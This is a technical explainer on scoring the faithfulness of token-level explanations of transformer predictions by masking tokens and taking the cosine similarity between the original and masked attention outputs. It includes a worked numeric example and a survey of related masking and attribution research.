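# Cosine similarity of attention outputs under masking as a test of explanation faithfulness

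## Attention layers, token explanations and faithfulness

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. When a transformer labels a film review negative or picks the next word of a sentence, people often want to know which input words led to that output, and many methods mark or rank these words. Different methods often mark different words for the same prediction, so researchers need to check the explanations against the model itself. One check hides words according to the explanation, reruns an attention layer (the part of a transformer that moves information between words), and uses cosine similarity to measure how much the direction of the layer's output has changed. No single paper introduced this score, and it has no settled name, but "attention-output similarity" is an adequate description. Judging the score requires knowing what an attention layer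 computes, what it means to list words as important, and what would make such a list correct.

### From tokens to an attention output

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). An attention layer updates the vector at each position with information from other positions. In models that generate text, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

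The layer does this through several attention heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives every token a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the head takes that position's query $q$ and computes its dot product with the key $k_j$ of each available token $j$. It divides the results by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a key, and passes them through the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

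$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_n \exp(q \cdot k_n/\sqrt{d})}$$

The numbers $a_j$ are the attention weights. They are positive and sum to one. (Some models use a different rule in place of softmax, and the properties of the weights change with it.) The head then adds up the value vectors in those proportions:

$$o = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

This vector $o$ is the attention output. For example, if three tokens have weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and values (1, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), the output is (0.8, 0.7). The attention weights alone would not show how much the second token contributes. It has less than a third of the first token's weight, but its value vector is three times as long, so it adds a vector of length 0.6 to the output, compared with 0.7 for the first token.

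Textbook descriptions of a whole layer glue the heads' results end to end and multiply them by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as giving each head its own block of the matrix, $W_O^{(h)}$, and adding the results:

$$o = \sum_h \sum_j a_j^{(h)} v_j^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}$$

"Attention output" can mean the vector at one position from a single head or from the whole layer, summed over its heads. Either way, it is a weighted sum of value vectors.

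The model adds that vector to the one already at the position, and a feedforward network, which handles each position separately, then adds its own result. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model multiplies the total at the final position by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

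Since all of this is addition, part of each attention output reaches the logits directly. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the logits as a sum with one term for every head, one for every feedforward block and one for the original embedding. The rest of an attention output's effect runs through later layers, which take the altered total as their input and can amplify a change, cancel it or be unaffected by it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do cancel, by adding the negative of what an earlier layer added. The layers also mix information across positions. Deep in the network, the vector at the word "waste" carries information from the words before it, so a weight on that position is no longer a weight on that word alone.

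Measuring how much an attention output has changed takes some way to compare two vectors. Cosine similarity compares their directions: divide the dot product by the product of the lengths,

$$\cos(o, o') = \frac{o \cdot o'}{\|o\|\,\|o'\|}$$

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on length, so doubling (4, 3) to (8, 6) leaves the result at 0.96.

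### What a token explanation claims

For scoring purposes, an explanation is a set or ranking of input tokens said to have mattered for a model's output. It is usually shown as a heat map, with the important words in darker colour. Highlighting a word this way is a causal claim that the model used it to produce the output. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) distinguishes what a model encodes from why it makes a given prediction, and warns that a model can encode information, such as a fact about grammar, without using it.

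*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) sorts the methods that produce these rankings by whether they use the model's internals, gradients, or changes to the input.

Token explanations drawn from inside a model usually come from its attention weights. The model has already computed them, so reading them takes almost no extra computation, but someone has to choose which heads and layers to use and how to average the weights.

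Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to each token. They compute the gradient of the predicted word's score with respect to the token's input vector, then use either the gradient's length or its product with the input vector as the token's importance. Ferrando and colleagues note that these methods have a known weakness, saturation, which led to refinements such as integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the real input.

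Occlusion, the most literal of the three methods, removes a token, runs the model again and records the drop in the probability of the original prediction. It needs one run per token, and it can miss redundant evidence because it removes words one at a time. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", deleting either one may leave the probability unchanged, in which case occlusion will rank both near the bottom.

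### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They argue that preferring the more sensible-looking of two conflicting heat maps confuses these properties. Lyu and colleagues point out that a printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. They also note that asking readers which words they would have relied on, and presenting their answer as the model's, would produce a perfectly plausible explanation that had nothing to do with the model.

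Mistaking a convincing explanation for a faithful one can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge trusts reasoning the model never used. Misleading explanations can also be produced deliberately. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to put very little attention on "he" and "she" while still using gender to make its predictions. Anyone inspecting the attention map would have wrongly concluded that the model was unbiased.

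Jacovi and Goldberg draw strict rules from this. People should not grade explanations for faithfulness, because anyone who could do so would already understand the model and need no explanation. The test should not use correct labels either, since a faithful method must explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes. An improvement in users' performance is also not evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though all the highlights were random.

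The common way to test an explanation on the model is erasure. Removing the tokens that the explanation ranks highest should change the model's decision, and removing the lowest-ranked ones should not. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests rely on a "linearity assumption", that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. They do not endorse this assumption, which fails for a phrase like "not bad", where the effect of each word depends on the other. They also think a yes-or-no verdict is too strict, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out and someone can always find an input on which it fails. They prefer to assess degrees of faithfulness for a particular model, task or kind of input. That is a good reason to want a numerical score, but Lyu and colleagues found no agreed formal definition of what it should measure,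 and the tests in use often give results that cannot be compared.

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) add that a faithful explanation should get the direction of a token's influence right as well as its size, because a token can matter a great deal by working against the prediction. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show the direction. Of the explanation methods they tested, raw attention was among the worst at identifying it.

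### The dispute over attention weights

For some years researchers presented attention maps as if they were explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly on BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions before a single attention layer pools the result. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of token importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

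Attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients and occlusion. On IMDb film reviews, their rank correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with occlusion (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). On a set of newsgroup posts, both correlations fell as low as 0.05 to 0.14. Changing the weights often had little effect on the model's output. In one negative review, most of the attention fell on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that favoured "was" and left the output at 0.01, and shuffling the weights at random moved the output by a median of 0.006. But altering the weights did change the prediction when the model recognised diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words reveal the answer. Replacing the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that treats each word separately raised the correlation with gradients on film reviews to about 0.65, which suggests that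 much of the problem comes from the BiLSTM mixing information between words before attention is applied.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether attention weights rank the inputs to the attention layer itself by importance. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the model's decision changed. In models that attend over the sentences of a document, typically ten or fewer, removing the most attended sentence left the decision unchanged in more than four out of five cases. Removing items in order of attention weight changed decisions after fewer removals than removing them at random, but ordering them by gradient often took fewer still. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

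The best-known reply is Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), which argued that "existence does not entail exclusivity." Attention offers *an* explanation, which need not be the only one, so a second set of weights with the same result does not make the original set meaningless. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, independently of the parameters that compute them, and so had never shown a working model that would produce the alternative weights.

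Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such models to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. On film reviews, they got a model with a clearly different attention pattern and the same accuracy. They also fed fixed attention weights to a small network that sees each word without its context. The original weights gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.905, even weights gave 0.863, and weights from an adversarial model gave 0.700. The adversarial weights scored well below the originals on three of the four datasets, so the learned weights had captured something about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter still cautioned against treating attention as the one faithful account of a prediction.

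Researchers disagree partly about what counts as a refutation. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models rest on the assumption that two models with the same predictions must reason the same way, so if their explanations differ, one must be wrong. Lyu and colleagues reject that assumption, and they seem right, because sorting algorithms can return the same list by quite different procedures. Two models that make the same predictions with different attention may likewise work differently.

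Seven years later, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) still calls the question contested, but the evidence now covers transformers. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Cirone (2026) compared four ways of ranking tokens in four language models of seven to eight billion parameters. They erased the value vectors of the chosen tokens and measured how much this worsened the models' predictions. Raw attention weights performed worst. Rankings improved when they accounted for the length of each value vector, and improved further when they accounted for its direction relative to the output. One reason raw attention does poorly is the attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little information. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and other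 widely used models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads. Cunningham and Cirone excluded sinks from their main erasure test, and raw attention still came last.

Dangal and Shakya changed the attention weights directly in several small models, raising the attention on punctuation and small grammatical words such as "of" and "the" by 16 to 24%. GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter LLaMA behaved no differently, a three-billion-parameter LLaMA possibly got worse, and the mixed effects in a fourth model roughly cancelled out. These results are suggestive at best, because the LLaMA runs used only two random seeds each and they confirmed the extra attention only at short range.

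Other researchers have had more success by using attention as an input to an explanation method instead of as the explanation itself. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a method that learns how much weight to give each head by fitting to the measured effects of removing parts of the input. Its rankings are about as good as those of methods that need far more computation. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) explains why this can work: an attention weight scales how much of a token's value vector enters the output, so it should carry some information about what would happen if the token were removed. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) similarly treat attention as a partial signal, to be trusted only after someone has intervened on the model and seen the effect.

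That standard applies equally to a ranking from gradients or occlusion. Applying it requires a way to measure how well a list of tokens said to matter meets the standard for a given model and input. The obvious start is to erase tokens and measure the effect. It is harder to decide whether to measure that effect in the model's final prediction or earlier, in the vector $o$ that the attention layer adds to the residual stream.

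## Computing the score step by step

Attention-output similarity measures how much erasing tokens changes the vector $o$, before the rest of the model processes it. The explanation under test can come from any method.

### From an explanation to a number

The first step is to choose a layer, a head and a position. The position should be the one where the model produces the output being explained, because an explanation of one prediction doesn't cover the vectors at other words. For example, *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) uses the vector at the blank for models that fill in missing words, and the vector at the step where the model generates the word for models that write from left to right.

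The score depends on whether it is computed from a single head's vector or the whole layer's. In the whole-layer vector, heads that add longer vectors count for more. Scoring each head separately and averaging the cosines weights all heads equally, including those that add almost nothing.

Next, run the model on the unmodified input and record $o$. Save the layer's queries, keys and values, since the second run can reuse them.

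The next step is to turn the explanation into a mask, a list of tokens for the layer to ignore. A ranking has no natural cut-off, so the evaluator has to choose how many of the top tokens to mask. The experiments in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) mask increasing shares of the context, up to 20%. They stop every position from attending to the chosen tokens but leave those tokens in the text, because deleting them would shift the positions of the others.

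Some methods give a token many scores, one for each position that attends to it. Cunningham and Cirone average these over the token's own position and all later ones, which gives the token one score per head. Masks used to compare two explanations should hide the same number of tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and longer spans, and sets a limit for each text so that all three kinds cover the same number of tokens.

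Run the layer again with the mask and record the new output, $o'$. Suppose the layer's inputs stay the same and the mask removes tokens before the softmax. The remaining weights then grow until they sum to one again, and for a single head

$$o' = \frac{\sum_{j \notin M} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j \notin M} a_j}$$

where $M$ is the set of masked tokens. (Other kinds of mask lead to other formulas.) The score for this head, position and text is $\cos(o, o')$. It is undefined if the mask hides every token the position can attend to, because the layer then has nothing to add up.

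The next step is to average over positions, heads and texts. In a left-to-right model, masking the explanation's tokens doesn't change the output at positions before the first masked token. The cosine at those positions is always 1, regardless of the explanation's quality, so the average should skip them. It is also better to average within each text before averaging across texts, or the longest texts will have too much influence on the score.

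Text length may also affect the cosine. *LOOKAT* (Karmore, 2026) used the same cosine to check a method for compressing the keys in GPT-2, a small language model. The cosine fell from 0.999 on 64-token texts to 0.903 on 1,024-token texts. This drop was measured under compression rather than masking, but it is still a good reason to compare explanations only on texts of similar length.

The mean cosine doesn't show how the values vary across heads. It is 0.99 if 99 heads have a cosine of 1 and one has a cosine of 0, but also if all 100 heads have a cosine of 0.99. Reporting the share of cosines below some fixed value alongside the mean distinguishes the two cases.

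The final step is to compare the cosine with those from random masks of the same size. Hiding any tokens will usually change the output a little, so a cosine of 0.97 is hard to interpret without this baseline. Tests that measure model performance already make this comparison. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) hides the 5% to 30% of features that an explanation ranks highest, then hides the same number chosen at random. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) counts an explanation as faithful if masking its tokens hurts performance more than random masking does, and as more faithful the larger the gap.

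The random tokens should come from the same pool as the explanation's tokens. The comparison is unfair if random masks can include an attention sink, such as the first token in many models, but the explanation cannot.

### Deletion and retention

An explanation that names a set of tokens $S$ gives two possible masks. The deletion form masks only the tokens in $S$. If those tokens mattered, the output should change a lot, so a low cosine supports the explanation. The retention form masks all the other tokens instead. If the tokens in $S$ were the ones that mattered, they should nearly reproduce the original output alone, so a high cosine supports the explanation.

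A score is therefore unreadable without its form. A cosine of 0.6 might be an excellent result for deletion and a poor one for retention. Subtracting in the right order gives both forms the same sign:

$$\text{deletion margin} = \overline{\cos}_{\text{random}} - \cos(o, o'_{\text{without } S})$$

$$\text{retention margin} = \cos(o, o'_{\text{only } S}) - \overline{\cos}_{\text{random}}$$

The bar denotes the average over random sets of the same size as $S$. The test deletes these sets in the first case and keeps them in the second. A positive margin favours the explanation in both cases.

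The margins still should not be averaged, because the two masks differ greatly in size. For a text of 200 tokens and an explanation of 10, deletion hides 10 tokens and retention hides 190. The two forms also test different claims. Deletion tests whether the layer's output depended on the named tokens, while retention tests whether those tokens are enough to produce it. An explanation that names only one of two redundant words, such as "dreadful" and "awful", can fail at deletion and still pass at retention.

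Both masks have counterparts in tests on a model's final output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* replaces the explanation's tokens with a neutral mask token, a few at a time, and records how the prediction changes. It then repeats the test, keeping the explanation's tokens and replacing all the others. Attention-output similarity differs only in that it measures the change at the attention output instead of the final output, but this can reverse the conclusion about whether an explanation is faithful.

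### A worked example

Suppose one position attends to three tokens, A, B and C. Their attention weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and their value vectors are (10, 0), (10, 0) and (10, 3). The attention output is

$$o = 0.4\,(10, 0) + 0.4\,(10, 0) + 0.2\,(10, 3) = (10,\ 0.6)$$

A simple classifier uses only the second coordinate. It multiplies that coordinate by 5 and subtracts 1.5 to get a logit, which here is 1.5. The standard logistic function turns this into a probability of 0.82 for the positive class. A and B have a zero in the second coordinate, so all the evidence for the positive class comes from C.

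Now delete A. The weights of B and C, 0.4 and 0.2, grow to 2/3 and 1/3, and the output becomes (10, 1). Its cosine with the original is

$$\frac{10 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 1}{\sqrt{100.36}\,\sqrt{101}} \approx 0.999$$

The same calculation for the other masks gives these results:

| Tokens the layer can use | Attention output | Cosine with the original | Probability of the positive class |
|---|---|---|---|
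| A, B and C | (10, 0.6) | 1 | 0.82 |
| A and B (C deleted) | (10, 0) | 0.998 | 0.18 |
| B and C (A deleted) | (10, 1) | 0.999 | 0.97 |
| C only | (10, 3) | 0.973 | above 0.999 |
| A only | (10, 0) | 0.998 | 0.18 |

One explanation names C and another names A. The first is correct. Deleting C reverses the classifier's decision, while deleting A makes it more confident, because A was diluting the evidence from C.

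The deletion form picks the correct explanation, but only narrowly. To four decimal places, the cosine is 0.9982 without C and 0.9992 without A. Rounding to two places gives 1.00 for both, which hides the difference between a mask that reverses the decision and one that strengthens it. Both cosines are close to 1 because all three value vectors share a large first coordinate, which the classifier ignores.

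The retention form ranks the wrong explanation higher. Keeping only A gives 0.998 and keeping only C gives 0.973, but the classifier changes its decision with only A, while with only C it keeps its decision and becomes almost certain. The cosine falls further with only C because the second coordinate moves from 0.6 to 3, four times as far as the move from 0.6 to 0 with only A. However, the classifier's decision changes at 0.3, which only the smaller move crosses, and the cosine doesn't take this threshold into account.

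Comparing against random masks does not correct the error. With three tokens, there are only three ways to keep one, and their average cosine is 0.990. The explanation naming A scores above that average and the one naming C scores below it, so the correct explanation, C, scores worse than chance in the retention form. In the deletion form, C scores better than the random average by 0.0007.

The numbers in this example were chosen to make the two forms disagree, and a real attention output has far more than two coordinates. The example shows that the two forms can disagree, but not how often they do in a trained model.

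### The same cosine in published work

Researchers have used nearly every part of this procedure, but for other purposes. None of the papers below masks tokens according to an explanation and then grades the explanation by the cosine between attention outputs. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) defines a similarly named faithfulness score, Attribution-Similarity, for models that answer a question and then explain the answer in a sentence. It uses cosine to compare two lists of relevance scores rather than attention outputs. One list shows which inputs mattered for the answer, and the other shows which mattered for the explanation.

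*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi et al., 2023) presents the most similar method, Value Zeroing, which is designed to measure how much each position in a layer draws on each token. It sets one token's value vector to zero in every head of the layer and leaves the queries and keys alone, so the attention weights don't change. It then takes the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between the old and new vectors at the position of interest. Unlike attention-output similarity, Value Zeroing compares the vectors at the end of the whole layer, after the feedforward network, and uses the distances to rank tokens instead of grading a ranking produced elsewhere.

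Mohebbi and colleagues tested the ranking on sentences where a single word determines the correct form of another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, the plural "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". They hid the verb and checked which words the model BERT relied on to fill the gap. Value Zeroing gave more of its total score to the deciding word than the other methods did, while raw attention did worse than random scores.

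They also blanked out input words one at a time and measured the drop in the probability of the correct answer. Value Zeroing scores, combined across layers, had a rank correlation with these drops of 0.26 for the original BERT and 0.31 for a version trained further on the task. Those were the highest correlations of any method they compared, but a token's effect on the model's internal vectors was still only weakly correlated with its effect on the prediction, even in sentences chosen to have one clear answer.

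Mohebbi and colleagues found the same pattern of results when they replaced cosine with Euclidean distance, which, unlike cosine, depends on vector length. This may not hold for attention outputs, because they come before the normalisation at the end of each BERT layer, which evens out much of the variation in length.

Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, use the cosine to build explanations for image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a vector without giving it a label. They hide random parts of an image, compute the vector $\bar{h}_n$ for each masked version, and take its cosine with the original vector $h$. The importance of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is

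$$R_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \cos(h, \bar{h}_n)\, M_{ij}(n)$$

where $M_{ij}(n)$ runs from 0 if mask $n$ hides the pixel to 1 if it leaves the pixel fully visible. A pixel scores highly if the vector tends to stay close to the original when that pixel is visible. This is the reasoning behind the retention form, applied to thousands of random masks instead of one mask taken from an explanation.

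RELAX also comes with a bound on how many masks are enough. To keep the error in $R_{ij}$ below $t$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is sufficient that

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

Wickstrøm and colleagues use 3,000 masks per image and state that this keeps the error below 0.01 with 99% probability. However, their formula gives an error of about 0.03 for 3,000 masks, and an error below 0.01 would require about 26,500. The same formula can guide the number of random masks in the procedure above, but it assumes cosines between 0 and 1, which holds for encoders whose outputs are never negative. Attention outputs can have negative entries, so their cosines can range from −1 to 1, and the same guarantee requires four times as many masks. This bound covers the worst case, so far fewer masks are enough if the random cosines lie close together.

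Wickstrøm and colleagues tested the faithfulness of their explanations separately rather than treating the cosine as proof of it. Their test scores an explanation by how a classifier's probabilities respond when pixels are removed. RELAX scored between 18.3 and 21.3, and gradient methods scored between 12.8 and 15.4. However, the classifier was AlexNet, an older network, and not one of the encoders that RELAX was explaining. The result is therefore better evidence that the highlighted pixels help in recognising images than that these encoders relied on them.

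Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, found a weakness in this use of the cosine. A pixel can bring a masked image's vector closer to the original merely by making the image look less like noise, which reveals little about what the encoder saw in it. They therefore measure similarity to a chosen set of reference images, the corpus $C$, and subtract similarity to a contrasting set, the foil $F$:

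$$\gamma(x) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\cos\big(f(x), f(c)\big) - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{u \in F}\cos\big(f(x), f(u)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the encoder. With dogs as the corpus and cats as the foil, pixels raise $\gamma$ when they make the image's vector more like a dog's than a cat's.

Lin and colleagues tested the resulting explanations by removing the top-ranked pixels first and tracking the probability of the image's class. A lower average probability means a better explanation. On ordinary photographs, the contrastive method scored 0.126, RELAX 0.160 and a random ranking 0.268. On X-rays of bones and joints, the scores were 0.415, 0.600 and 0.629. RELAX, which uses plain similarity to the original, was thus clearly better than chance on photographs but barely better on X-rays.

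They also graded the explanations by $\gamma$ itself, and their own method scored highest. Lin and colleagues call this unsurprising, since the method was built to track the same quantity. Attention-output similarity has the same problem when the explanation under test comes from Value Zeroing or a similar method, because a high score would then mainly show that two similar calculations agree.

Both groups give reasons for choosing the cosine. It has no settings to tune, unlike alternatives such as the Gaussian kernel, which has a width but no principled way to choose it. Many image encoders learn by maximising cosines between vectors, so the cosine is a natural way to compare their outputs. Wickstrøm and colleagues also cite earlier work arguing that a vector's direction carries most of its meaning, and Lin and colleagues wanted results comparable with RELAX.

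Only the lack of settings clearly applies to attention outputs. Language models usually learn by predicting tokens, which involves no cosines between attention outputs, and each output enters the residual stream at its full length. The cosine is better suited to systems whose final product is the vector. *A clinically motivated self-supervised approach for content-based image retrieval* (Wickstrøm, Østmo and colleagues, 2022) applied RELAX to a system that finds similar liver CT scans by comparing their vectors. Any change in a vector's direction can alter which scans the system returns. In one example, RELAX showed that an encoder trained only on everyday photographs was relying on the spine instead of the liver.

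Engineers who compress language models compare attention outputs directly. While a model writes, it caches the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and for long texts this cache can take up as much memory as the model. In *AnchorKV*, Khalaf, Shamshoum and colleagues (2026) describe a way to shrink the cache twentyfold without dropping any token. To check it, they ran an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on texts of about 32,000 tokens. For every combination of layer, head and text, they took the cosine between the attention outputs with the full and the compressed cache. They plotted the whole distribution of cosines rather than an average, and marked a line at 0.9.

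On a task of finding one planted item in a long text, 0.2% of the cosines fell below the threshold, compared with 8.4% for the best rival method. On a task that draws on many words spread through the text, the figures were 0.3% and 24%.

Khalaf and colleagues use the cosine to judge how well a compressed cache preserves the layer's calculation, which is a separate question from whether the answers are correct. There is no explanation to grade, but the rival methods in this comparison shrink the cache by eviction. They score the tokens, largely by how much attention they receive from the last part of the prompt, then keep about 5% and discard the rest. Computing the cosine after eviction uses the same arithmetic as the retention form, with the eviction score in place of the explanation. The 24% figure therefore roughly indicates how often a small set of highly attended tokens fails to reproduce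 a head's output when the relevant information is spread widely.

Karmore calls the same cosine "output fidelity". With keys compressed 64-fold in GPT-2's first attention layer, it averaged 0.957 over three text samples. The attention weights changed much more, with only about 79% of the five most attended tokens staying in the top five. So quite different attention patterns can produce outputs that point in nearly the same direction.

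## Choosing how to mask

The earlier formula for $o'$ assumes that the layer's inputs stay fixed and that masked tokens are removed before the softmax. Researchers also mask tokens in other ways, most of which produce a different $o'$. The same explanation can therefore score well with one masking method and badly with another.

### What each mask does inside the model

Deleting a token from the text is the most obvious way to hide it, but this shifts the later tokens, and transformers use position when they compute attention. The position under study moves too, so the evaluator has to find it again before comparing outputs. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* gives the need to retokenize the shortened text as another reason to avoid deletion.

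Replacing the token leaves the other tokens in place. BERT and similar models have a mask token, which they learned to fill in during training, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses whichever mask token the model provides. *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace characters instead. A mask token or a space has its own key and value, so it still receives attention and adds a vector to the output. The cosine therefore measures the difference between the original word and its replacement, rather than the effect of removing the word. Padding tokens, which bring short texts up to a common length, cause the same problem unless the evaluator blocks attention to them.

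Setting the token's embedding to zero seems closer to removal, but a zero vector can still receive attention. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* zeroes the vectors of the chosen features and leaves the sequence length and the attention mask unchanged. If a zeroed vector produces a key of zero, its dot product with any query is 0, and it contributes exp(0) = 1 to the softmax sum. If the token's original score was −2, it used to contribute only exp(−2), or about 0.14, so zeroing the embedding has increased the attention on that position.

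Blocking attention to a token's key gives that token a weight of exactly zero. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, does this by adding a mask $M_{ij}$ to the attention score from position $i$ to token $j$ before the softmax. A mask of 0 keeps the connection, and −∞ removes it because exp(−∞) is 0. The other weights then grow, as in the formula for $o'$.

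Value Zeroing sets the value vector to zero, which removes only the term $a_j v_j$ from the output. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gets the same result for a single position by setting $a_j$ to zero after the softmax. For one softmax head, blocking the key and zeroing the value produce outputs that differ only in length, so both have the same cosine similarity to the original output.

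The remaining option is to swap in a different word that fits the sentence, such as "charming" for "dreadful". The text stays natural, but the new word can also affect the output, so a large change could come from removing "dreadful" or from adding "charming".

### One layer or the whole input

Deleting a token, replacing it and zeroing its embedding all change the input before the first layer. Every later layer then computes its queries, keys and values from altered vectors, both at the hidden token's position and at every position that has attended to it. If the score comes from layer 20, the attention output there can change because the hidden token's value is missing, because other positions carry different information, or because the query at the position under study has changed.

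Blocking a key or zeroing a value in layer 20 has a much narrower effect. Earlier layers have passed information about the word to other positions, and layer 20 can still attend to it there. In a review that ends "The film was dreadful.", the vector at the full stop may reflect the verdict. Blocking "dreadful" in one layer leaves that information in place, so a cosine near 1 would not show that the layer's output was independent of the word.

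He and colleagues measured how much the effect of masking depends on which layers are masked. They gave Qwen3-8B, a language model with 36 layers, short texts that mention a name and then ask for it. They used 100 names and five prompt templates, and blocked attention to the name in eight consecutive layers at a time. Blocking it in the first half of the model caused few or no errors. Blocking it in the second half often made the model fail, but mostly when the blocked layers fell in one of two groups. Between those groups, around layer 24, blocking caused almost no failures in four of the five templates.

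They also stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, while still letting the final position attend to it directly. Almost half the time, the model then gave a different version of the name instead of copying it exactly, such as "George" for "Orwell". On two templates, it often gave the wrong name or none at all. Restoring the connections in just two layers, such as layers 5 and 6, recovered much of the lost accuracy on those templates. The other words usually affected how strongly later layers attended to the name, rather than storing the name itself. This influence is easy to overlook because blocking attention at a late layer leaves it in place.

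Information can bypass a single blocked layer through the residual stream. Blocking several layers at once reduces this problem, so *VLA-Trace* blocks a window of layers. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which studies how a model chooses between named options, blocks every head in windows of four layers or in all layers. Blocking connections changes the model's computation as well as the information available to it, so a drop in performance might only show that the model works badly with any of its connections missing. To control for this, *Deneb-Vritra* also blocks other kinds of connections in the same layers.

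Even a wider block tests something different from an edit to the text. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) distinguishes what each kind of test can show. Changing an input token shows whether the model is sensitive to it, but not where or how the model uses the information. Replacing an internal vector shows where the model carries something important, but not which feature of that vector matters. An explanation that highlights input words is a claim about the model's sensitivity to those words. Blocking one layer instead tests where the model reads a word, which the explanation may not cover.

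### Distribution shift

All these masks can produce inputs unlike those in the model's training data, a problem called distribution shift. This makes the result ambiguous, because a large change in the output may mean that the hidden words mattered, or only that the model handles damaged inputs unpredictably.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of hiding words from BERT and RoBERTa: blocking attention to them, replacing them with the mask token, deleting them, setting their embeddings to zero, and averaging the model's predictions over likely replacement words. They hid randomly chosen words in film reviews and sentence pairs, using models from ten training runs, and measured how much worse the predictions became. Because the words were chosen at random, any difference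 between methods came from how the words were hidden, not from the quality of an explanation.

Some methods disturbed the models more than others, and Hase and colleagues used the attention mask in their later experiments. Averaging over replacement words was over ten times slower than the alternatives, even with only ten samples per text, according to the paper's supplement. Hase and colleagues object to unfamiliar inputs mainly because a model's response to them depends partly on its random starting weights and its default preferences among the answers. An explanation's score on such inputs therefore partly reflects things the model did not learn from the data.

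The damage also shows in the model's internal vectors. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, replaced words with an "unknown word" token, most important first, until the classifier changed its answer. They averaged the vectors in the second-to-last layer of BERT and RoBERTa, and found that cosine similarity to the average ordinary text fell as they masked more words. On film reviews averaging about 12 tokens, masking two important words moved the vectors far outside the region that ordinary reviews occupied.

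In one of their examples, a classifier gave a film review containing "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99.1% chance of being positive. Hiding the three most important words lowered this to 71.7%. Hiding two more raised it to 94.8%, although the only word left was "words".

Crothers and colleagues scored models by how few words they had to mask to change the answer. On a set of Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or harmless, BERT and RoBERTa had similar F1 scores, 90.3 and 90.7, but their masking scores were 30.4 and 11.8. Masking failed to change BERT's answer on 9% of comments and RoBERTa's on 86%. Both sets of explanations came from integrated gradients, so the gap is weak evidence of which model is easier to explain.

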